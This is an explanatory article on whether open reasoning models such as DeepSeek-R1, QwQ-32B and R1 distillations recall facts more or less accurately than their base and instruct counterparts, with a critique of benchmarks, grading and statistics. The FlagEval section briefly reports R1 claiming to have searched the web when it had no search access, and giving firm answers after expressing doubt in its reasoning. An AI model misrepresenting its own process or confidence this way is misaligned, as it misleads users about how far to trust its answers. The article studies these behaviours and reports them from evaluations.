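# Factual accuracy of open reasoning models compared with their base and instruct counterparts

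## What is compared with what, and how is factual accuracy measured?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. What it learned includes facts, such as names, dates, places and who recorded which song. When a user asks for such a fact and the model has no search engine or document to consult, it must answer from its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Researchers call this a closed-book question.

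Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. This training raises scores in mathematics and programming by wide margins, but its effect on factual recall is less clear. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* with two conflicting reports. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported a gain on the factual test SimpleQA, while OpenAI observed more fabrication in o3 than in o1. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six groups of models and reported far more hallucination on all three of their benchmarks after reasoning training.

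Open models allow a closer comparison than OpenAI's do, because anyone can download a reasoning model and, in most cases, the model it was trained from. The result still depends on which model researchers compare the reasoning model with and how they score the answers.

### Base, instruct and reasoning models

Every model discussed here began with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may respond to a question on its own with more questions instead of an answer. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by putting three worked examples before each question they gave a base model, and they gave the chat-trained models the same examples.

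An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They often continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the DeepSeek family, DeepSeek-V3-Base is the base model, DeepSeek-V3 is the instruct model, and DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning model.

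Studies compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. Ideally, this is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which the reasoning training started, since any difference between the two then comes from that training. An instruct model is often more practical because it is what a user would otherwise run, but it may have had training that the reasoning model did not. The choice of counterpart can change the size of the measured difference. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 report, DeepSeek-V3-Base answers 20.1% of SimpleQA correctly, DeepSeek-V3 24.9% and DeepSeek-R1 30.1%. R1 therefore scores 10.0 points higher than the base model and 5.2 points higher than the instruct model.

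### SFT, then RL: DeepSeek-R1

The first of the three pipelines starts with SFT on long reasoning examples, known as a cold start, and then applies RL. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case, though its training was more complex than this.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by RL alone on DeepSeek-V3-Base. The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the answer in proportion to its advantage:

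*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Fixed rules set the rewards by comparing mathematics answers with known solutions and running programs on test cases. They also gave a further reward for placing the reasoning between designated markers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek-AI built R1 in four stages.

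1. **Cold start.** The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero to thousands of problems, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators put them into a more natural style. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result.
2. **First RL stage.** GRPO ran with rule-based rewards and an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. **Second SFT round.** The team sampled new solutions from the stage-2 model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, among them writing, translation and factual question answering, partly from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuning data.
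4. **Second RL stage.** This ran for 1,700 steps. General instructions, with rewards from models of human preference, entered only in the last 400.

Accounts differ on which model stage 3 started from. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes stage 3 as continuing from the stage-2 model. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base in both SFT rounds. If the supplement is right, the released R1 is DeepSeek-V3-Base after one round of SFT on about 800,000 examples and the second RL stage, and the earlier stages affected it only through the examples they helped produce.

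R1's training also went beyond mathematics and code. The RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, mostly in chemistry and biology, and 66,000 general prompts, some of them for factual question answering. A change in R1's factual accuracy could come from long reasoning, from training on this material, or from both.

### RL only: DAPO-Qwen-32B

The RL-only pipeline skips the cold start and applies RL directly to a base model, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a complete recipe of this kind, with code and data, in *DAPO*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 competition mathematics problems, which they rewrote where necessary so that every answer was an integer that a simple rule could check. For example, a problem with the solution (*a* + √*b*)/*c* became one that asked for *a* + *b* + *c*.

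In each round the model wrote 16 answers to a problem. An answer earned +1 if its final integer was correct and −1 otherwise, with a further penalty if it approached the length limit of 20,480 tokens. The team discarded problems on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing. They also removed standard GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

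The recipe raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. The reward did not depend on recalling facts. The rule also gave "I don't know" the same −1 as a wrong answer, so the model had no incentive to decline to answer.

### Distillation only: R1-Distill-Llama-8B

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek-AI made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B for two to three epochs (passes through the data) on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The team did not use RL because it wanted to demonstrate distillation by itself. It acknowledged that RL could have improved the distilled models substantially, and left that work to others.

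According to the *Nature* supplement, 49% of these examples are mathematics, 26% are code, 22% are general material, and the rest are science and logic. The average example is about 5,400 tokens long. DeepSeek-AI reported the distilled models' scores in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, but not on SimpleQA, so outside researchers had to measure their closed-book recall.

According to the supplement, R1 and the models distilled from it share the same SFT data. R1 differs from R1-Distill-Llama-8B in that it started from a much larger model (671 billion parameters rather than 8 billion) and had a final RL stage. Comparing the two therefore cannot isolate the effect of RL, but comparing each with its own starting checkpoint at least removes the difference in the base models' factual knowledge.

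### Which model stands beside which

The table shows the models' lineages, grouped by pipeline as in Yao and colleagues. DeepSeek-AI reports the starting points for the DeepSeek models, and Yao and colleagues report the rest. A dash means the study did not include the model in its accuracy or hallucination comparison.

| Reasoning model | Pipeline | Training started from | Counterpart in Yao and colleagues | Counterpart in Li and Ng |
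|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT-then-RL | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT-then-RL | Not named | Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B | SFT-then-RL | A base model that was never released | GLM-4-9B (instruct) | – |
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT-then-RL | GLM-4-32B-Base, as Yao and colleagues treat it | GLM-4-32B-Base | – |
| QwQ-32B | RL; cold start not stated | Not named | – | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
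| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL-only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-Base | – |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | – |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL-only | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | – | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
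| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation-only | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation-only | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B, labelled "Base" | – |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation-only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base | – |

These are models of 2025, and newer releases have since replaced them, among them the GLM-5 that *AsyncOPD* (2026), a paper on distillation, cites.

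Several pairs are less well matched than their names suggest, most clearly those with the two smallest distilled Qwen models. DeepSeek-AI built these models on Qwen2.5-Math, a line specialised for mathematics, but Li and Ng compared them with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recalls fewer facts than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, part of the gap may have existed before distillation. A fair test of the distillation would compare R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

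Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the instruct model because running DeepSeek-V3-Base would have taken too much computing power and no online service offered it. Their Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same weights with reasoning on and off, so it measures the effect of reasoning before answering, but not how reasoning training changed the facts stored in those weights.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, Yao and colleagues call the counterpart a base model, but DeepSeek-AI give the reasoning model's starting point as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Yao's team probably ran the instruct model and mislabelled it. If so, the pair is sound but belongs with the instruct comparisons.

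Sampling settings also differ within some pairs. Yao and colleagues ran the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 and DAPO-Qwen-32B at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random). They appear to have used each model's usual settings, which is reasonable but adds a small difference unrelated to training.

### What the questions look like, and who grades them

**SimpleQA** has 4,326 short questions, each with one accepted answer. The questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, so scores are low. DeepSeek-V3 gets about a quarter right, and many smaller models get fewer than one in ten.

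A language model compares each response with the question and reference answer, and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading instructions use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. A response that gives Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty is correct. A response that gives only "Malia" is incorrect, and so is one that gives a wrong name, even if hedged. "I don't know" is not attempted, as is a response that gives Malia and admits to being unsure of the other name. Vague numbers are also graded as not attempted. If the reference answer is 120,000, "around 100,000" is not attempted, but "100,000" is incorrect.

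**TriviaQA** began as a reading-comprehension test, with documents that contain the answers. Yao and colleagues left out the documents, which made its 17,944 validation questions closed-book. They also replaced the original scoring, which required a word-for-word match with the reference answer. That scoring would mark "Brunei" wrong on a question about which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, because the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei.

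Yao and colleagues graded answers on both benchmarks with the SimpleQA grading instructions, using Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode as the grader. Qwen3-32B is also one of the models they compared, so it graded its own answers. The grader mostly compares each response with a supplied reference, which leaves limited room for bias. Yao and colleagues still list possible grader bias as a limitation, and they did not test how much a different grader would change the results.

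The number of questions limits how small a difference these benchmarks can detect. When two models each score about 5% on SimpleQA, chance alone can produce a gap of roughly 0.9 points in either direction, at the 95% level and treating the two results as independent. When they score near 25%, the gap can be about 1.8 points. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower because both models answer the same questions. Even so, a half-point gain on SimpleQA is weak evidence of a real difference, while a twenty-point gain on TriviaQA is far larger than chance would produce.

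Li and Ng used three other benchmarks, and reported a hallucination rate for each:

- **TruthfulQA** has questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs. The model writes an answer, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose predicts whether it is truthful. The hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers.
- **HalluQA** is a Chinese-language test that works in the same way, with GPT-4 as the judge.
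- **HaluEval-QA** gives the model a question and two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the factually correct one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong picks, so guessing at random would yield about 50%.

HaluEval-QA is the furthest from ordinary recall, since the model is shown the right answer and only has to recognise it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluLens* that developers' training data now contain TruthfulQA, that some of its reference answers are wrong and that its metrics penalise models too heavily. Leaked questions could distort a comparison in either direction, depending on which model was trained on more of them.

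Bang and colleagues also object to the loose use of the word "hallucination". They reserve it for output that conflicts with a model's training data or with the text the user supplied, and treat factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as a separate matter. If a model's training data end in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. A model hallucinates if it describes the stock of a bookshop that never existed. By this standard, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA measure factuality, even when studies that use them have "hallucination" in their titles.

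### Accuracy, wrong answers and abstention

With the three SimpleQA grades, four figures describe a model's performance:

- accuracy: correct answers divided by all questions;
- wrong-answer rate: incorrect answers divided by all questions;
- abstention rate: declined questions divided by all questions;
- accuracy among attempted questions: correct answers divided by correct plus incorrect answers.

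The first three always add up to 100%. A model can therefore become more accurate and give more wrong answers at the same time, if it declines fewer questions. Take two imaginary models, each given the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 280 |
| Incorrect | 350 | 620 |
| Declined | 400 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 28% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 35% | 62% |
| Abstention rate | 40% | 10% |
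| Accuracy among attempted questions | 41.7% | 31.1% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A but also gives far more wrong answers. It attempts 300 more questions, and gets 30 more right and 270 more wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, A scores 250 − 350*c* and B scores 280 − 620*c*. The scores are equal when *c* is one ninth, so A is better for a user who minds a wrong answer more than a ninth as much as they value a right one.

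A scores higher here on accuracy among attempted questions, but this measure can also be misleading. A model that answered ten easy questions and declined the other 990 could score 100% yet be almost useless.

The wrong-answer rate comes closest of these figures to measuring fabrication in a short-answer test, but it also counts outdated facts and responses that never reach a usable answer. Answers of several paragraphs need a different measure, factual precision, which is the share of their checkable claims that the evidence supports.

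Studies rarely publish all four figures. Yao and colleagues, who concluded that only the SFT-then-RL models gained in accuracy, graded with the three-way instructions but reported only accuracy. Where accuracy fell, their published results don't show whether the lost correct answers became errors or refusals. Li and Ng's figure for HaluEval-QA comes from a format with no option to decline, so a model that would otherwise decline has to guess.

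## Is DeepSeek-R1 more accurate on facts than DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek-AI's own results for the finished models are mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 answers 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for V3. On Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, V3 scores 68.0% and R1 63.7%. Outside researchers also disagree about which model is more accurate.

### DeepSeek-AI's figures

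R1 answered about 225 more of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly than V3 did, far more than chance would produce. DeepSeek-AI saw this as a sign that R1 handles factual questions well, and noted that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scores higher than GPT-4o on this test.

DeepSeek-AI published only the share of correct answers, not how often each model was wrong or declined to answer. R1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 5.2 points higher than V3's, so R1 could have given more wrong answers only if V3's abstention rate was more than 5.2 points higher than R1's.

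R1 scores 4.3 points lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a difference of about 129 of the test's 3,000 questions, which is also more than chance would explain. DeepSeek-AI attributes the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety RL, a part of its final training stage that rewards harmless responses. DeepSeek-AI says R1 would score over 70% without safety RL.

If a model refuses a question it would have answered correctly, its accuracy falls, but the refusal doesn't add a false statement. If it would have answered wrongly, refusing prevents a false statement and leaves accuracy unchanged.

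Suppose that R1 without safety RL would get 70% of the Chinese questions right and 30% wrong, and that the questions it refuses are of average difficulty. It would have to refuse 9% of all questions for its accuracy to fall to 63.7%, and its wrong-answer rate would then be 27.3%. V3 gets 32.0% wrong if it never declines. On these assumptions, R1 would be less accurate than V3 but also wrong less often, unless V3 declined more than 4.7% of the questions.

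DeepSeek-AI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The team did not report how many questions R1 refused or which ones, and it gave no detailed results for a version without safety RL. The checkpoint from just before the final RL stage scored 66.9%, so accuracy fell during that stage, but only by about half as much as the claim implies. The rest of the stage may have improved recall while the safety training reduced it, in which case removing only the safety training could produce a score above 70%.

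### An independent test of rare facts

The FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published all three grades for both models in *FlagEval Findings Report* (September 2025). The team revised the report after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

Team members wrote more than 100 short questions about rarely documented facts from their own specialist fields. One asks how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. They avoided public benchmarks because developers may have trained their models on them, deliberately or by accident. After checking the wording and sources, they kept 39 questions that at least one model in a sample had answered incorrectly. These were easier than SimpleQA's questions, which OpenAI had filtered using stronger models.

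Each model answered every question four times, giving 156 responses per model. GPT-4.1 mini graded them using the official SimpleQA instructions. The DeepSeek models were newer than those in DeepSeek-AI's own comparison. V3-0324 and R1-0528 are updates from March and May 2025, and V3.1 is a later model that can answer with or without reasoning. The table shows results for these models and three pairs of open Qwen3 models. The ± figures are standard deviations over the four runs.

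| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75.0% ± 5.3 | 22.4% ± 5.3 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.7% ± 6.1 | 25.0% ± 4.9 | 1.3% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 67.9% ± 4.9 | 32.1% ± 4.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 71.2% ± 3.2 | 28.8% ± 3.2 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking off | 46.8% ± 3.2 | 50.6% ± 3.2 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
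| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking on | 50.6% ± 2.5 | 46.2% ± 2.1 | 3.2% ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 57.7% ± 3.3 | 39.7% ± 3.3 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 34.0% ± 3.2 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 49.4% ± 2.5 | 46.8% ± 3.8 | 3.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 52.6% ± 3.3 | 42.9% ± 4.4 | 4.5% ± 1.3 |

The FlagEval team wrote that R1-0528 "seems to hallucinate a bit more" than V3-0324, based on four more wrong answers out of 156. V3 gave 117 correct answers and 35 wrong ones and declined 4 times, while R1 gave 115 correct answers and 39 wrong ones and declined twice.

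The runs vary too much to show that either model is more accurate. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, to about 2.7 points for V3's accuracy and 3.1 for R1's, so the difference between the models has a standard error of about 4 points. With only four runs each, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. R1 scored 1.3 points lower than V3, but the result is compatible with R1 being anywhere from 11 points less accurate to 9 points more accurate. It is therefore also consistent with the 5.2-point gain that DeepSeek-AI reported on SimpleQA.

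This margin covers only the random variation between repeated runs. The choice of questions adds uncertainty, because a model that would answer 75% of all such questions correctly could easily score from 61% to 89% on a set of 39. Some of this error cancels out when both models answer the same questions. Still, asking 39 questions four times gives much less information than asking 156 different ones.

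In the table's four other pairs, the reasoning version gave more correct answers, by 3 to 6 points. Only the gap between the two 2507 models exceeds the margin of error from repeated runs, and it barely does. Every pair answered the same 39 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be. The team saw no correlation between reasoning and the number of correct answers across all the models it tested, including closed ones.

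Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, shows the pattern that DeepSeek-AI proposed for R1 in Chinese. With reasoning on, it declined 14.7% of questions, up from 7.7%. Its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 68.6%, but its wrong-answer rate also fell, from 20.5% to 16.7%. R1-0528 did not show this pattern in the FlagEval test, where it declined slightly fewer questions than V3-0324.

### What R1 wrote before answering

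The FlagEval team also had GPT-4.1 mini look for undesirable behaviour in each model's chain of thought. It found the following in R1-0528's responses to the 39 factual questions:

- in 14.1%, the certainty of the final answer did not match that of the reasoning, for example when R1 expressed doubt and then gave a firm answer;
- in 5.1%, the reasoning indicated a guess;
- in 1.9%, the reasoning was clearly redundant;
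- in 1.3%, R1 claimed to have searched the web, although it had no access to a search engine;
- in 0.6%, the final answer differed from the one R1 had reached in its reasoning.

The 14.1% is about 22 responses, while R1 declined to answer only twice. A user who reads only the final answer would often miss doubts in R1's reasoning.

Reading the reasoning would not expose every error either. R1 gave 39 wrong answers, but GPT-4.1 mini marked only about 8 responses as guesses, so at least 31 wrong answers were not marked as guesses. In these cases, R1 may have recalled a wrong fact and reasoned from it as though it were true.

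These rates are low for an open reasoning model. For Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking on, GPT-4.1 mini found guessing in 60.5% of the responses and mismatched certainty in 83.6%. The team checked a sample of the automated judgements by hand and found very few clear errors. But V3 writes no separate chain of thought to compare with R1's, so these counts can't show whether reasoning caused R1's mistakes or merely preceded them.

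### V3.1 with thinking on and off

R1 and V3 share a base model, but DeepSeek-AI trained them on different examples and with different rewards, which could have changed how well they recall facts or how readily they decline to answer. The FlagEval team's results are also uncertain because providers can run the same model with different settings. The team ran the older DeepSeek models on a mixture of DeepSeek's official service and outside providers, because DeepSeek had replaced V3 and R1 with V3.1 on its own service.

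DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because, like Qwen3-32B, it uses the same weights with thinking on or off. It gave 111 correct answers and 45 wrong ones with thinking on, and 106 correct and 50 wrong with thinking off. It answered every question in both modes, so the difference can't come from a change in how often it declined. The gain of about 3 points is well within the 95% margin of roughly 7 points, so the result only weakly suggests that reasoning helped.

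As with Qwen3-32B, switching thinking on and off can't show whether reasoning training damaged the model's stored knowledge. V3.1 with thinking off scored 7.1 points below V3-0324, which is consistent with such damage, but the margin of error for that difference is about 9 points, and the two releases differ in other ways.

### Where the studies disagree

Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate than V3 on short factual questions, while Li and Ng reported more hallucination in R1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found R1 less precise and less detailed than V3 in answers several paragraphs long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave both models 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries, with a passage for each. R1 scored 70% and V3 69% when the passages were correct, and both models repeated the false answer 78% of the time when the passages were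 false. Because the models were given passages, these results don't measure how well they recall facts from memory.

| Study | Test | R1 compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | SimpleQA | More accurate, by 5.2 points |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Chinese SimpleQA | Less accurate, by 4.3 points |
| Yao and colleagues | SimpleQA and TriviaQA | More accurate |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 39 new questions about rare facts | Less accurate by 1.3 points, well within chance |
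| Li and Ng | TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA | More hallucination |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Long answers | Less precise |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | Questions with a supplied passage | About equal |

The evidence suggests that R1 is more accurate than V3 on short English questions with a single answer. DeepSeek-AI had an interest in a good result for its new model, but Yao and colleagues, who did not, found a difference in the same direction. The worked examples in Yao and colleagues' prompts may have lowered R1's score, since DeepSeek-AI found that such examples consistently reduce its performance. The FlagEval result is for later releases of both models and is too imprecise to count against this evidence.

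More frequent refusals could explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, if DeepSeek-AI is right about the refusals. They can't explain a worse result on HaluEval-QA, which has no option to decline.

The conflict with Li and Ng more likely comes from the type of question. Writing down related facts first may help a model recall a name or date on SimpleQA that it would otherwise miss. TruthfulQA is difficult because its questions have familiar false answers, and extra reasoning could lead a model to one of them. Testing this explanation would require running the same releases of R1 and V3 on both kinds of question, with the same prompts and grader, and reporting all three grades.

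## How do QwQ and the distilled models compare with ordinary instruct models?

Li and Ng reported large losses in truthfulness for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. An independent test of programming facts supports their finding for the distilled models but contradicts it for QwQ-32B. Some of the scores Li and Ng reported are also too low for missing knowledge alone to explain.

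*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* first came out in May 2025 under a different title and appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

### Scores on three benchmarks

The table gives the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA (817 questions) and HalluQA (450), and the share of correct picks on HaluEval-QA (10,000).

| Model | Type | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
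| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 8.8% | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 18.2% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 19.7% | 33.5% | 26.9% |
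| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 23.2% | 29.6% | 23.7% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 27 to 30 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every test. Its 3.1% on HalluQA is about 14 truthful answers out of 450. The Llama pair differs by 8 to 22 points and the DeepSeek pair by 8 to 19. All of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. R1's 8.0-point deficit on HalluQA comes closest to its 95% margin, which is about 6.5 points.

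Li and Ng charted hallucination rates for the instruct counterparts of QwQ-32B and the 14B distillation but left these rates out of their table of scores. They described the rise in hallucination across the three benchmarks as dramatic. QwQ-32B scored below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three, although it has more than four times as many parameters.

The paper's abstract attributes the increase to reasoning-oriented RL, which is more than these comparisons can support. Of the six reasoning models in the original comparison, only R1 and QwQ-32B had RL. Li and Ng included the other four, which are distillations, because they reason in a similar style, but their losses can't be evidence about RL because they never had it.

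Two closed models in the same table also show no sign of the decline seen in the open models. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on TruthfulQA (62.4% to 59.0%), HaluEval-QA (70.2% to 62.6%) and HalluQA (56.0% to 53.1%). However, only the HaluEval-QA difference is clearly larger than chance would explain, and the two models may not share a base model.

Later writers have sometimes repeated the general claim without these exceptions. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites this study and the one by Yao and colleagues as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, but Yao and colleagues found less in models trained with SFT and then RL.

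### Where R1's answers went wrong

To find the cause of the errors, Li and Ng drew 200 HaluEval-QA questions at random from those that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They read R1's responses and sorted the errors into four types:

- **Intermediate reasoning error**, the most common type: a false step in the chain of thought led to a wrong answer.
- **Inconsistency between reasoning and answer**, the second most common: the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong.
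- **Overthinking**: R1 had already written reasoning that supported the right answer, but continued and ended with the wrong one.
- **Other**: for example, the output was incomplete, or the answer R1 gave did not match the reference.

Li and Ng suggested that RL may encourage faulty steps because it rewards only the final answer. The hand check is compatible with this but doesn't test it. If a model misremembers a singer's birthplace in its reasoning and answers accordingly, that counts as an intermediate reasoning error, but a model answering directly could have made the same mistake because of the same gap in its knowledge.

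The sample also contains only questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. There must have been at least 1,880 of these, because R1 scored 18.8 points lower than V3 on a 10,000-question test. R1 probably also got some questions right that V3 got wrong, but Li and Ng did not examine those. Examining V3's errors in the same way would have shown whether false steps are more typical of R1 or common to any model that writes out its reasoning.

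The "other" category shows that some of R1's lost points came from incomplete output. Li and Ng did not check whether this was also true of the distilled models, which scored much lower.

### Scores below chance

R1 scores 51.8% on HaluEval-QA, barely above the 50% expected from picking between the two candidates at random. QwQ-32B and all four distilled models in the table score well below that.

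If the false candidates sound convincing, models may have chosen them more often than the true ones, which could explain part of the shortfall below 50%. This is a poor explanation for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 11.6%. If that model had given a usable answer every time, it would have chosen the false candidate on 88.4% of the questions, and reversing its choices would produce a score of 88.4%, higher than any model's in the study. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to distinguish true from false that well and still usually name the false answer.

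It is more likely that many responses contained no answer that the scoring procedure could use. Let *u* be the share of such responses and *p* the accuracy of the rest. If an unusable response counts as wrong, the score is:

*s* = (1 − *u*) × *p*

If the usable answers are at least as accurate as guesses, *p* is at least 0.5 and *u* is at least 1 − 2*s*. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that minimum is 1 − 2 × 0.116, or 76.8%.

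| Model | HaluEval-QA score | Smallest share of unusable responses, if the rest are no worse than guesses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6% | 76.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.6% | 70.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6% | 40.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4% | 23.2% |

These figures depend on the assumption about guessing, and a preference for convincing false answers would lower them. The two instruct models also fall below 50%, so the problem affects them too, but it appears to affect reasoning models more. That alone could produce the differences within the 7B and 8B pairs. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could recognise correct answers as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does and still score 27 points lower on this test.

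### Output limits, answer format and temperature

Under the prompts that Li and Ng printed, the model must reason between one pair of markers and put only its final answer between another. If the scoring program reads only the second pair, a model gets no credit when it names the right candidate elsewhere or reaches its output limit while still reasoning.

Li and Ng don't state the output limit they used for evaluation or how they extracted the answers. The README of their code repository, nusnlp's *FSPO* (2025), doesn't either, but it refers readers to the evaluation scripts. In their own training runs, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which would cut off many long chains of thought if the same limit applied to evaluation. DeepSeek-AI allowed up to 32,768 tokens, according to its model card as quoted by AISBench, an evaluation toolkit.

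R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score of 33.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 suggests that the limit was higher than 2,048 tokens, at least in mathematics, because such problems usually require long solutions. If Li and Ng ran that test themselves, they must have allowed the model enough tokens to reason at length, but they may have used different settings for the factual tests.

They set the temperature to 1.0 for every model. OpenCompass's guide to evaluating DeepSeek-R1 uses 0.6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also excludes the least likely tokens at each step. Using the same temperature for both members of a pair can put the reasoning model at a disadvantage because its responses are longer. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the response off course, a 100-token answer would go wrong about 1% of the time and a 2,000-token chain of thought about 18% of the time. The real effect would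 be smaller where the model corrects its mistakes.

The prompts ask both kinds of model to reason before answering. This helps the comparison because the models in each pair then differ in their training, not simply in whether they wrote out any reasoning.

### What survives these objections

The HaluEval-QA scores of QwQ-32B and the distilled models can't be used to measure factual knowledge. The TruthfulQA and HalluQA scores are harder to assess because the model writes its own answer, so there is no 50% chance level to compare them with. Unfinished or badly formatted responses could lower those scores as well. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores of 6.9% and 3.1% are low enough to suggest that this may have happened.

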